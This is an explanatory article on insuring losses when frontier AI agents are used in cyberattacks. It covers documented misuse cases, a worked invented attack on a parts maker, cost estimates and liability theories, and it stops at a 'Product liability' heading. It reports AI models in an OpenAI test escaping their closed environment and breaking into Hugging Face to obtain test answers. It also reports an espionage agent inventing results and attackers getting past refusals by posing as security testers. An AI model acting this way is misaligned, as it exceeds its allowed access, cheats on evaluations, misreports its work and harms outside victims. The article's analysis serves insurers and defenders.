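# Insuring losses when frontier AI systems are used to attack others

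## How a frontier AI system becomes the means of an attack, and what insurance does

Insurance against AI-enabled attacks covers the losses that organisations suffer when somebody uses a powerful AI model to break into their computers, defraud them or extort money from them. It draws on two older kinds of insurance, cyber and liability. Cyber insurance already pays firms for the cost of break-ins. The reinsurer Munich Re estimates that this market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Liability insurance pays the compensation that a policyholder legally owes to other people. It is relevant because a victim may try to recover its losses from the company whose model the attacker used.

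A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software through which people use it. Most people use these models as chat assistants, but the more important software for attacks is the agent, a program that lets the model run a command on a computer, read the result and choose the next command, repeating this for hours if needed. A technician can use an agent to find and fix weak points in their firm's network, and a criminal can use the same agent to look for weak points in a stranger's. AI companies train their models to refuse to help criminals, and they close the accounts of people they catch, but both defences sometimes fail.

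### Three situations

People use "AI attack" for three kinds of event, which differ in who loses money or who is to blame for the loss.

Attackers can target an AI system itself. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, handled several break-ins in which criminals took over a firm's cloud account and ran AI models at the firm's expense. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reported fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases, and $1 million in total in the worst. The firm that pays for the AI access bears the loss, much of which is a bill.

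A person can use an AI system to attack somebody else. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) calls this misuse, as distinct from capability failure, where the system is not good enough for its task, and misalignment, where the system is good enough but has goals that conflict with its user's. Misuse is awkward for an insurer because the model has done what its user asked. The victim is an outsider who may never have heard of the AI company, and the insurance problem is mainly about such outsiders.

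Finally, an agent can attack without anyone telling it to. To the victim this looks much like misuse, with an unknown intruder, stolen passwords and machines to rebuild. But there is no criminal to blame, and the organisation running the agent may be the AI company itself. This raises the question of whose intent counts, which depends on policy wording and law.

Real incidents do not always fit one category. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which criminals broke into a firm and stole its AI key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an AI company. For roughly three weeks they used the key to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The firm was a victim of theft, but on paper it was also the customer whose account carried out the later attacks.

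### Documented cases

AI companies have become a main public source on misuse because they can see what attackers type. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. Claude Code then helped to find ways in, collect passwords and sort the stolen files. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

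The demands ran from $75,000 to over $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than use the common tactic of locking victims' machines. The difference would matter to an insurer because a firm whose computers keep running loses less income, though it still has to pay investigators and lawyers. Anthropic did not publish what any victim paid or lost.

Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group it had detected in mid-September and identified as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major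 steps, often within minutes.

The group wanted information, so there was no ransom to count. The agent also made up results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has since shrunk. By November 2026, Google's researchers had found a criminal tool that discovers and exploits software weaknesses without human direction, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

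More recent misuse cases reach more victims at a time. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted several groups that it suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One group broke into a business software vendor and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. An attacker took data from thousands of customer organisations through a different software vendor. In a separate case, a Russian-speaking criminal copied about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or sale.

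These attackers used models less capable than Anthropic's best at the time, the Fable and Mythos classes, and they don't seem to need new methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly go after known, unfixed weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, cyber insurers will see more losses of a kind they already know.

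However, we cannot tell from these reports how many such cases there are. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* describes a broader Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That study includes only bans with enough detail to analyse. It leaves out attackers who went unnoticed and everyone who used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run out of its maker's sight.

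The best-documented attack by agents acting on their own came in July 2026, against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous agent system entered through the company's data-processing software and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not know whose model had carried out the attack.

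Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, and nobody had told them to attack any real company. But they found an unknown flaw in software there, used it to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They also got into four accounts on four other services.

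Reuters wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed attacks by their agents on companies without direct human instruction, and that none of the incidents had caused reported damage. Hugging Face nonetheless rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and went to the police, and a cyber insurer would normally expect to pay for much of that work. OpenAI may also face legal costs. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued the company over the breach, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public, which it denies.

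### The parties and their insurers

An ordinary burglary involves a thief, a victim and the victim's insurer. Misuse of a hosted model (one that runs on the AI company's computers and that customers use over the internet) involves at least one more company and often two.

| Party | Its part | Insurance it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Uses the model to harm others, through a paid account, a stolen key or a downloaded model | None that would pay for its own crime |
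| AI company | Develops the model and offers access to it | Liability cover for claims by others; cyber cover for attacks on itself |
| Business that builds on the model | Sells a product, such as a coding tool, that runs on the AI company's model | The same two kinds, usually with lower limits |
| Victim | Suffers the attack; need not be a customer of either company | Cyber cover for its own losses, and for claims by people whose data it held |
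| Victim's customers and suppliers | Wait for goods, or lose data that the victim was holding | Their own policies, if the wording reaches that far |

In principle, the attacker owes the victim for the full loss, but the victim rarely knows who the attacker is. Attackers may also be judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little money within reach of a court to pay what they owe. Weil and colleagues give this as the reason for asking whether the developer or provider of the AI system should be liable too. The victim's insurer also has reason to seek payment from the AI company. Once it has paid a claim, it can usually sue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation, and an AI company with billions in revenue is a more promising defendant than an anonymous extortionist.

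### How insurance works

Insurance replaces an uncertain large loss with a certain small one by pooling risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an attack that costs $2 million. Each firm's expected loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. That average is no use to a firm on its own, which loses either nothing or $2 million in any year. Across all 1,000 firms, about ten will suffer an attack, for a total loss of about $20 million, with a standard deviation of about 31% of the total. With 10,000 firms, the standard deviation falls to about 10% of the total. For *n* firms with independent losses and a yearly probability *p*, this ratio is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)), so having 100 times as many firms reduces it to a tenth.

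The premium is the expected loss plus a loading. The loading covers brokers, staff, claims handling, the capital that an insurer has to hold against bad years, and profit. With a loading of $10,000, each firm in the example would pay $30,000 a year against an average loss of $20,000. Firms buy insurance even though it costs them more on average, because a $2 million loss at a bad time could close them.

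First-party cover pays the policyholder's own losses, such as recovery work and lost income. Liability cover, also called third-party cover, pays what the policyholder legally owes to others, and usually the cost of defending the claim. After an attack, the victim would claim on its first-party cover and the AI company on its liability cover, so two insurers may argue over the same loss.

No policy pays for everything. The retention (or deductible) is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a retention of $250,000 and a limit of $5 million above it, the insurer pays $1.75 million of a $2 million loss. It pays $5 million of an $8 million loss, and the policyholder bears the other $3 million. A sublimit puts a lower cap on one kind of loss, so a policy might pay up to $5 million in all but only $500,000 towards a ransom. Exclusions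 remove cover for some causes of loss altogether. According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, many cyber policies now exclude state-sponsored attacks. That exclusion could have left victims of the 2025 espionage campaign without cover.

Retentions also reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. In *Managing AI Risks*, an interview about insurance and AI, Wolff (2026) explains that insurers use deductibles for this and also set requirements, as fire insurers do with sprinklers or smoke detectors. Since most policies run for a year, an insurer can change its requirements at each renewal as the technology changes. With misuse, however, the victim can secure its own systems but has no say in how carefully the AI company screens its customers.

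Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. The insurer of the 1,000 firms expects claims of $20 million and might pay a reinsurer to cover any claims above $30 million in a year. The reinsurer does the same for insurers that cover storm damage, ships and factories elsewhere, and relies on them not all having a bad year at once.

### Six conditions for an insurable risk

An insurer can comfortably take on a risk that meets six conditions. Few risks fully meet all six, and when a condition is poorly met, insurers mostly respond by raising the price, lowering the limit or adding an exclusion.

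1. The loss happens by chance. A cyberattack passes this test even though a criminal plans it, because what counts is whether the policyholder could know that it was coming.
2. The insurer can assess the odds and the likely size. Car insurers manage this easily, since drivers report nearly every accident. Firms often keep cyberattacks secret, and Wolff points out that an investigator looking at a piece of malicious software may not be able to tell how much of it an AI wrote. Claims have also risen in late 2026, so even good records from earlier years may mislead.
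3. Losses are largely independent of each other. Everyone does not crash their car on the same day, but a flood reaches a whole town at once.
4. There is a maximum. A policy limit caps what an insurer owes to one customer, but it does nothing about the number of customers who claim. Weil and colleagues think that the worst AI catastrophes, with damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, may be beyond what insurers can take on.
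5. Buyers can afford the price. If an insurer cannot tell whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1% or 3%, it may charge for 3%. The expected loss in the example then goes from $20,000 to $60,000 before any loading, and a firm that believes in 1% will probably go without.
6. The policyholder did not cause the loss on purpose. This rules out the attacker. It is not normally a problem for the victim, or for an AI company whose customer lied about what he was doing.

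For misuse of frontier AI systems, independence looks like the weakest of the six. Many attackers use the same few models, and once a trick gets past one model's safeguards, all of them can be using it within days. In the pool of 1,000 firms, raising the correlation between any two firms' losses from zero to just 0.01 increases the standard deviation of the total loss from 31% of the expected loss to about 104%. Growing the pool then no longer helps much, because the figure is still about 100% with 10,000 firms. Reuters found some insurers already discussing exclusions for events in which a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once, although most were clarifying their existing wording rather than excluding AI.

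### An invented attack

The following attack is invented, including the attacker, the companies and all its figures. An attacker opens a paid account on a hosted frontier model under a false name and claims to be a professional security tester. Over three weeks he directs an agent at 40 firms and gets into 12 of them. This is modest compared with the real cases. In the August 2025 case, a criminal working alone reached 17 organisations in about a month.

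One of the 12 makes machine parts. It has yearly revenue of $150 million and a gross margin of 40%, so 40 cents of every dollar of sales remain after the direct cost of making the goods. The firm has no contract with the AI company and does not use its model. The attacker copies the firm's files, disables the servers that schedule production, and demands money. The plant stops for nine days while its customers wait for parts.

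The parts maker has a cyber policy and the AI company has liability insurance. Some of the other 11 firms may well have bought cover from the parts maker's insurer. At first the parts maker knows only that an intruder has been in its network. The AI company has the record of what the attacker typed and what the model did for him, but it does not yet know that the parts maker exists.

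## What an attack costs the victim and the AI company

The parts maker starts losing money on the morning its plant has no production schedule, and it may still be finding new losses a year later. A claims adjuster works out for the insurer how much the policyholder has lost. Some losses are easy to measure, such as an investigator's invoice that the firm has paid. Others depend on what would have happened without the attack, such as how many parts the plant would have sold, and honest people can disagree about these by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

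In the invented attack, the parts maker loses $4.28 million. It refuses to pay the attacker, so the total includes no ransom.

| Loss | Amount | How the adjuster gets the figure | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remediation (finding the intruder, rebuilding machines) | $1.20m | Invoices from outside firms | First day to about three months |
| Gross profit lost over nine days | $1.48m | Sales records and a forecast | During the stoppage, though the final figure takes months |
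| Overtime and temporary staff | $0.30m | Payroll and agency invoices | First weeks |
| Legal advice and notification | $0.50m | Invoices | Weeks to months |
| A lost contract | $0.80m | Estimate of the profit it would have brought | When the customer leaves |
| Total | $4.28m | | |

This attack is severe compared with those in insurers' records. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers about 38,000 paid cyber claims in the United States since 2019. Half of them cost more than $83,000, and one in forty cost more than $5 million. Among firms of roughly the parts maker's size, with $25 million to $250 million in revenue, the median was about $96,000, and even the extreme cases cost no more than 2% of yearly revenue. The parts maker loses 2.9% of its revenue, or 2.3% excluding the contract, which insurers' data would probably miss.

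Verizon's figures add the policyholder's retention to what the insurer paid or expects to pay. They leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation, so Verizon treats them as a minimum.

Other studies give very different averages. The insurer Coalition's average claim in 2025 was $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average breach at $4.99 million, more than 40 times as much. Coalition averages the claims its policyholders file, including many small ones, whereas IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches and included the business they lost afterwards. An insurer setting a price needs something like Coalition's number, but a firm deciding how much cover to buy would be unwise to rely on it.

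Cyberwrite, a company that models cyber losses, argues that the gap between insurance claims and actual losses is much larger for the worst attacks. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company examined 26 documented incidents from 2013 to 2025 and found losses of up to 140 times its benchmark for the largest insurance claims. Cyberwrite sells the models it recommends for setting insurance limits, and the 26 incidents were well-known disasters rather than a sample of ordinary attacks. But it is probably right that claims data miss a lot of losses.

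### Remediation

A firm that has been attacked pays for remediation, which means removing the intruder and getting its machines working again. Forensic investigators first copy the logs and the affected machines, work out how the intruder got in, and check whether the attacker left another way in. If technicians restore the servers before the investigators finish, the attacker may still have a working password and can shut everything down again. To restore the machines, technicians wipe them, reinstall software and copy data back from backups.

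Forensic costs are mostly for skilled labor. A 2022 profile of the Israeli response firm Sygnia, Globes' *החברה מתל אביב שגובה עד מיליון דולר על עצירת תקיפות סייבר*, listed its prices as $100,000 to $200,000 for a team for two weeks and up to $1 million for a long, complicated case. Most victims spend far less. Verizon found a median of about $25,000 for incident response, which appears in more than 60% of claims, and about $21,000 for restoring data. At the high end, these costs were around $480,000 and $390,000, respectively.

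The parts maker spends more than those two high-end figures combined, because investigators have to check every machine that the attacker could have reached. An agent probably increases this cost, because it can try far more machines in three weeks than a person could, and investigators must check the ones it only visited as well as the ones it damaged.

Remediation is among the easier losses to insure because nearly all of it is invoiced. Disputes are usually about improvements. If a firm replaces a ten-year-old server with a better protected one after an attack, the adjuster may say that part of the price is an upgrade and not a loss.

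Privacy lawyers, known in the trade as breach coaches, join within the first day or two to guide the firm through its response. Part of their job is to work out whom the firm has to notify, because laws in many places require firms to tell people when someone steals their personal data. The firm then pays for letters, a call centre and sometimes a year or more of credit monitoring. Adjusters used to estimate these costs from the number of stolen records, but NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025), which analyses 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, found that this number does not correlate well with the total cost of an incident.

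NetDiligence groups forensics, legal guidance, notification and public relations as "crisis services". Among claims that included any of these services, their average cost was $152,000 for firms with less than $2 billion in revenue and $3 million for larger firms.

The parts maker's $0.5 million covers advice and notices only. If people whose data it held sue, that cost will come much later. In Verizon's data, outside liability fell from 11% of losses in 2023 to 4% in 2024, but the recent figures are incomplete because lawsuits can take years to reach a payment. Lawsuits can also be expensive before anyone wins. The insurer Chubb points out that US companies often pay a non-refundable fee for each filing in a mass claim, and these fees can exceed $10 million for 10,000 claimants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (2026).

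### Interrupted business

The parts maker sells $150 million of parts a year, or about $411,000 a day. At its 40% margin, each day without sales costs it about $164,000. Over nine days:

$150 million ÷ 365 × 40% × 9 = $1.48 million

The two sides can dispute every number in the formula. Dividing by 365, for example, assumes that the plant runs every day. If it runs only on weekdays, about 250 days a year, it earns $240,000 of gross profit per working day. A nine-day stoppage that starts on a Monday then includes seven working days and costs $1.68 million, while one that starts on a Saturday includes five and costs $1.2 million.

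The margin can also understate the loss, because direct costs normally include machine operators' wages, which a firm rarely stops paying during a nine-day stoppage. If those wages come to 10 cents of every dollar of sales, the firm loses another $370,000. But some customers will wait. If the plant works weekends afterwards and delivers a third of the delayed orders, the lost profit falls by about $490,000, though overtime costs rise. The example leaves out both effects, but a real adjuster would spend months on them, usually with a forensic accountant, because nobody can tell how many sales the firm recovered until it has had time to win them back.

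Most attacks don't stop a business. Verizon found interruption losses in only about 10% of claims, but they made up about 22% of the total amount. Interruption's share of known losses rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. NetDiligence reported an average interruption loss of $1.2 million across 316 claims from firms with less than $2 billion in revenue, so the parts maker's loss is close to average for a firm whose operations stop. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, caused 81% of those claims.

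The worst cases are much larger. Two firms in NetDiligence's data, a manufacturer and a healthcare company, each lost more than $90 million to interruption in 2022, and each had less than $700 million in revenue. At the parts maker's 40% margin, losing that much would take at least 117 days without any sales. The insurer At-Bay's largest interruption claim was capped at the policy's $5 million limit, and the actual cost was probably much higher, according to At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026).

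Interruption is harder to insure than remediation because the victim partly controls how long it lasts. A firm with tested backups might restart in two days, while one that has never practised a recovery might need three weeks, and an insurer can't easily tell them apart beforehand. The loss also spreads to firms the attacker never touched. The parts maker's customers may have to stop production while they wait for parts. Insurers call this contingent business interruption. Verizon's data had a separate category for it from 2024, when it made up 13% of known losses.

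### The shortage of responders

All these figures are based on the assumption that the victim can find help, but in late 2026 many could not. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most saw a sharp rise in breaches in October, and many put the increase at 30% to 100% over October 2025 or the rest of 2026. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, said his company turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June.

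Not every firm agreed. Sophos and Huntress said their October incident counts were flat from a year earlier. Rapid7 saw 41% more incidents but no rise in severe ones, and one of its vice-presidents was wary of the idea that AI-assisted attackers were overwhelming defenders. The firms also count different things, such as calls, cases and critical cases, and response firms have some interest in saying demand is high. Still, they lose money when they turn away customers, so I don't think the shortage is only marketing.

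A shortage of incident responders raises the cost of a claim because responders can charge more or a case can take more hours. Sophos reported 23% more billable hours in October although its number of incidents had not risen, which suggests that each case took more work. Meanwhile the victim waits, and its plant stays closed. Paying a ransom may not speed up recovery. Segal described an American firm that agreed to pay, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back later.

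If the parts maker's remediation bill rises by 23% and it waits three extra days for a team, the same attack costs 18% more. The higher bill adds $276,000 and the delay adds $493,000, which raises the total from $4.28 million to $5.05 million.

An insurer faces that increase on every open claim at once. The pool of 1,000 firms expects ten attacks a year at $2 million each, or $20 million in total. If a surge brings 15 attacks and each costs 18% more, the total rises to $35.4 million. The extra attacks alone would have raised it to $30 million, the point at which the reinsurer in that example starts to pay. Property insurers have the same problem after hurricanes, when many damaged houses need roofers in the same month. Cyber insurers often agree hourly rates with response firms in advance, which limits the price but doesn't help if the firm has nobody free.

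### Extortion and fraud payments

A ransom is easy to measure because the victim knows how much it paid. The adjuster converts the cryptocurrency into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of payment and adds the negotiator's fee.

Attackers seem to base their demands on the victim's size. Verizon previously found that the median opening demand was about 1.3% of the victim's revenue, which would be $1.95 million for the parts maker. Victims who pay often pay less than the first demand. Akira, a ransomware gang behind many of At-Bay's 2025 claims, demanded an average of $1.2 million and collected an average of $452,000 from those who paid, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026).

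Most ransomware victims now refuse to pay. Verizon found that 31% paid, and advisers to NetDiligence put the figure at 15% to 20%. But the few large payments matter a lot, and NetDiligence counted 50 ransoms of $10 million or more.

Ransoms are awkward to insure because coverage may lead attackers to demand more. The criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 case based his demands on victims' financial records, and a firm's insurance policy may well be among the same files. When an attacker has stolen data, the ransom buys only a promise to delete it.

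Fraud is different because an employee sends the money willingly. Someone posing as a supplier or a senior manager asks for a payment, and the firm may not notice until the real supplier complains weeks later. AI helps criminals impersonate these people. Hemenway (2026), in *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses*, quotes a claims executive on cases in which criminals combined email, audio and video so well that employees thought they were discussing confidential business with senior executives. At the insurer Travelers, fraud and email compromise now account for about half of cyber claims, and their frequency rose 57% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

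The average theft in At-Bay's 2025 claims was $285,000, and the largest was $9.65 million. The adjuster subtracts whatever the bank recovers, which can be a lot if the victim reports the theft quickly. Coalition's recoveries in 2025 averaged $202,000 per incident. Fraud is hard to insure because the controls depend on employees. A policy can require them to phone a known number before changing a supplier's bank details, but a busy employee may skip the call.

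The parts maker has no fraud loss, but the attacker's other 11 victims might, because he can copy a firm's invoices once he has read its email.

### Staff

The parts maker pays $0.3 million for overtime and temporary staff. Its technicians work through the weekend, its planners re-enter orders by hand, and an agency sends people to answer the phones. The adjuster compares the payroll with a normal month's and treats the difference as the loss.

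This leaves out salaried employees who do the extra work for no extra pay. If 20 managers, each costing the firm $3,000 a week, spend three weeks responding to the attack, that is $180,000 of their time. The firm would have paid those salaries anyway, so an adjuster will normally count nothing, and the example doesn't either. But the firm still loses the value of the sales calls and maintenance they skipped.

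Attacks can also exhaust staff, though this takes longer to show. The insurer Hiscox surveyed 6,800 security decision-makers in the UK, Europe and the US. Among those whose organisations had suffered a successful attack, 69% reported burnout, high stress or a toxic workplace culture afterwards, and 31% reported higher costs for staff or outside experts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attacks Cost Organizations $52,000 on Average* (2026). The 69% figure combines three different complaints and doesn't measure resignations. In a 2022 IBM survey of 1,100 professional responders, 64% had sought help for insomnia, burnout or anxiety, according to Mint's *Rise in cyberattacks stretches and stresses defenders*.

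If the parts maker's head of IT leaves eight months later, most likely because of both the attack and a better offer, the firm will pay a recruiter and probably a higher salary for his replacement. Reuters lists ransom payments, business interruption, system recovery, forensic investigations and legal costs among the losses that cyber policies cover. The list doesn't include burnout, replacement hires or the lost time of salaried staff, and no ordinary cyber policy names them.

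### Reputation

One of the parts maker's customers, worried about late deliveries and stolen drawings, moves to a competitor. The customer had been buying $1 million of parts a year and had two years left on its contract. At a 40% margin, the parts maker loses $0.8 million.

The loss from a customer leaving depends on how long it would otherwise have stayed. If the customer comes back after a year, the loss is $0.4 million. If it would have renewed and stayed for five years, the loss is $2 million. The adjuster also has to ask whether the customer was about to leave anyway, and the customer has no reason to answer honestly.

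There is decent evidence that victims lose business. In the Hiscox survey, 29% of victims reported losing business opportunities or partnerships, and among small Irish firms the figure was 36%, according to TechCentral.ie's *SMEs suffer average of 34 hours disruption following effective cyberattack*. Lost business is also one of the largest items in IBM's average breach cost. Together with detection and escalation, it accounts for $3.18 million of the $4.99 million average, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

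The evidence that the loss lasts is much weaker. Hiscox asked about attacks in the previous 12 months, so its survey can't show whether customers had come back by the third year. The most recent breaches in IBM's study were only five months old when IBM published it. An underwriter at Hiscox Ireland said that the effects of an attack can continue long after a firm restores its systems, but she gave no figures, and Hiscox sells cover against such attacks. Hinton reports that several small firms in Cyberwrite's cases closed for good, but Cyberwrite did not choose its cases to be typical. A firm that sells through long contracts, like the parts maker, will probably feel the loss at least until its former customer's contract with its new supplier runs out.

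Buyers don't agree on how much reputational damage matters. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, and reputational damage ranked below hacking, liability and disruption among their worries about generative AI. In the Irish survey, 48% put reputation or customer trust among their greatest business risks, slightly ahead of downtime. The questions differed, so both results may be right.

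Some insurers sell cover for income lost to bad publicity, usually for a fixed number of months. Ordinary policies generally don't cover long-term loss of customers, and they may not cover attacks on reputation that involve no break-in, such as a fake video of a chief executive. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) lists reputational deepfakes among the risks outside traditional cyber incidents.

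### What misuse costs the AI company

Once the AI company discovers what the attacker did, it has work to do, and some of that work is expensive. This is true even though nobody broke into the company's own computers and the attacker paid for his account.

| Cost | How to measure it | When it appears | Does an ordinary policy name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating abuse and reviewing logs | Investigators' hours | Within days of an alert | No |
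| Closing accounts | Refunds and lost subscriptions | Same day | No |
| Warning victims | Hours spent identifying and reaching them | Days to weeks | No |
| Rebuilding safeguards | Engineers' time and computing | Weeks to months | No |
| Delaying a release | Forecast profit without the delay | Months | No |
| Extra security and support staff | Payroll | Months, and often permanent | No |
| Regulators' inquiries | Lawyers' invoices, and any fines | Months to years | Sometimes, for legal defence |
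| Lost customers | Cancelled contracts against a forecast | At renewal | No |

The table leaves out any compensation that the company owes to victims. None of the claims studies has a category for the costs in the table, and AI companies rarely publish them, so any figures are guesses. The first few items are probably cheap. If five investigators spend three weeks on the attacker's account at $150 an hour, the bill is $90,000, and more if they also have to search for other accounts that used the same trick.

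Warning victims may prevent more loss per dollar than any other measure. The AI company has to identify the 40 firms that left traces in the attacker's logs and find somebody at each who will believe the message, which might take a few days. If the warning reaches the parts maker before the attacker disables its servers, it saves the firm $1.48 million in lost profit and probably much of its other losses. But the victim and its insurer also learn from the warning which company's model the attacker used, so a company worried about lawsuits might hesitate to send it. An insurer that covers the company's liability would therefore have good reason to pay for warnings, since each one could prevent a claim.

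The cost of fixing safeguards is harder to insure. After an attack, the company may retrain its filters to catch the false story the attacker told. Filters that block more criminals will usually block more honest security testers too, and some of those testers will switch to other providers. An insurer would also struggle to separate the cost of repairing a safeguard from the cost of improving it, which the company would have wanted to do anyway. The same dispute arises over replacing old servers with new ones, but safeguards involve far more money.

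A delayed release could cost more than everything else combined. Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million of gross profit a month, and the company holds it back for a month to fix its safeguards. The company loses the whole $50 million if customers go to a rival, but very little if they wait. Insuring delays might encourage useful caution, but the company chooses how long to delay, and an insured loss should happen by chance.

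Regulators' inquiries come closest to what existing policies cover, because they produce legal bills, and they can last for years. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about agents acting on their own, but a regulator could ask much the same questions about safeguards after misuse.

Insurers sell policies written for AI, but these mostly cover problems other than attacks. Reuters names Armilla AI, Munich Re's AiSure and AXA XL as sellers of cover for models that underperform, produce false information or infringe intellectual property. In the parts maker's case, the model did none of those things. It worked well for the attacker, and the AI company would pay for most of the clean-up itself.

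## When the AI company must compensate the victims

The attacker owes the parts maker the full $4.28 million, but he used a false name and may have no money that a court can reach. Weil and colleagues doubt that a law could make such people carry liability insurance, especially those who use open-weight models.

The parts maker will therefore seek compensation from the AI company, whose liability insurer needs to know whether a company can be liable for its customer's crime. US courts don't seem to have decided this for a cyberattack. Weil and colleagues describe four kinds of claim that might succeed, and a victim can bring several in one lawsuit.

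| Claim | What the parts maker would have to prove | Does carelessness matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The AI company owed it a duty of care and broke it, which caused a loss the company could have foreseen | Yes |
| Product liability | The company sold a product with a defective design or warning, and the defect caused the harm | Partly, because courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable |
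| Abnormally dangerous activity | The company did something uncommon that is very risky even when done carefully, and that risk caused the harm | No |
| Vicarious liability | The AI agent committed a wrong while working for the company | No |

### Negligence

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects ordinary tort law to govern frontier AI until legislators write stricter rules. He defends negligence, with reservations, as the most flexible part of that law.

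The parts maker has no relationship with the AI company, and courts are reluctant to hold a business liable for someone else's crime against a stranger. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in marketing and distributing the guns. An AI company would rely on that reasoning. The parts maker's best reply is that a gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, whereas the AI company ran the model on its own computers for all three weeks and could have closed the attacker's account at any time. The maker of an open-weight model can't cut off an attacker this way, so a claim against it would have to challenge the decision to release the model.

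If there is a duty, the next question is what a careful company would have done. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for the standard of a prudent expert in the field. It cites an old case holding that tugboat owners should have carried radios for weather warnings, even though most of the industry didn't. By the same logic, it argues, a company that has safety logs must act on them. In the invented attack, the logs showed one account probing 40 firms.

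Weil and colleagues are less optimistic for victims. They expect courts to ask narrow questions, and they don't think a court would call a company careless merely for offering an agent. Since nobody knows how to prevent misuse reliably, a victim may also struggle to prove that any particular precaution would have worked. But they expect some companies to become liable by ignoring the industry's best practices.

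One common test of whether a company was careless compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars debate it. Suppose that the attacker's 12 victims lost a total of $15 million, and that checking the identity of every customer who wants help with security testing would cost the AI company $10 million a year. Under this test, the company was careless to skip the check if it would have stopped five such attackers a year, preventing $75 million of losses, but not if it would have stopped one every two years, preventing $7.5 million a year. Most of the evidence for the cost of the check and the losses it would prevent is in the company's own records.

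The company will also argue that the crime was an intervening cause, which broke the chain between its carelessness and the loss. But a crime usually doesn't break the chain when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' room keys on the counter can't simply blame the burglar. AI companies have published reports about customers who did what this attacker did, so they would find it hard to argue that his attack was unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow the defence only when the attacker used a sophisticated jailbreak, meaning a sophisticated trick to get a model past its safeguards. This attacker pretended to be a security tester, which is not sophisticated, and the criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 case told the same lie.

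*Acting with AI* (2026) points out that foreseeing misuse in general does not settle how to divide the blame. It proposes using the log of the user's exchanges with the AI as the main evidence. The parts maker would also have to show that the model made a difference to the attack.

How the loss is divided among the defendants matters a lot to the insurer. Suppose a jury puts 70% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the AI company and 10% on the parts maker, which had left a known weakness unfixed. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the attacker's share from the AI company, which would pay 90% of the loss, or $3.85 million. If each defendant pays only its own share, the AI company pays $856,000. US states differ on which rule they use.

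### Product liability

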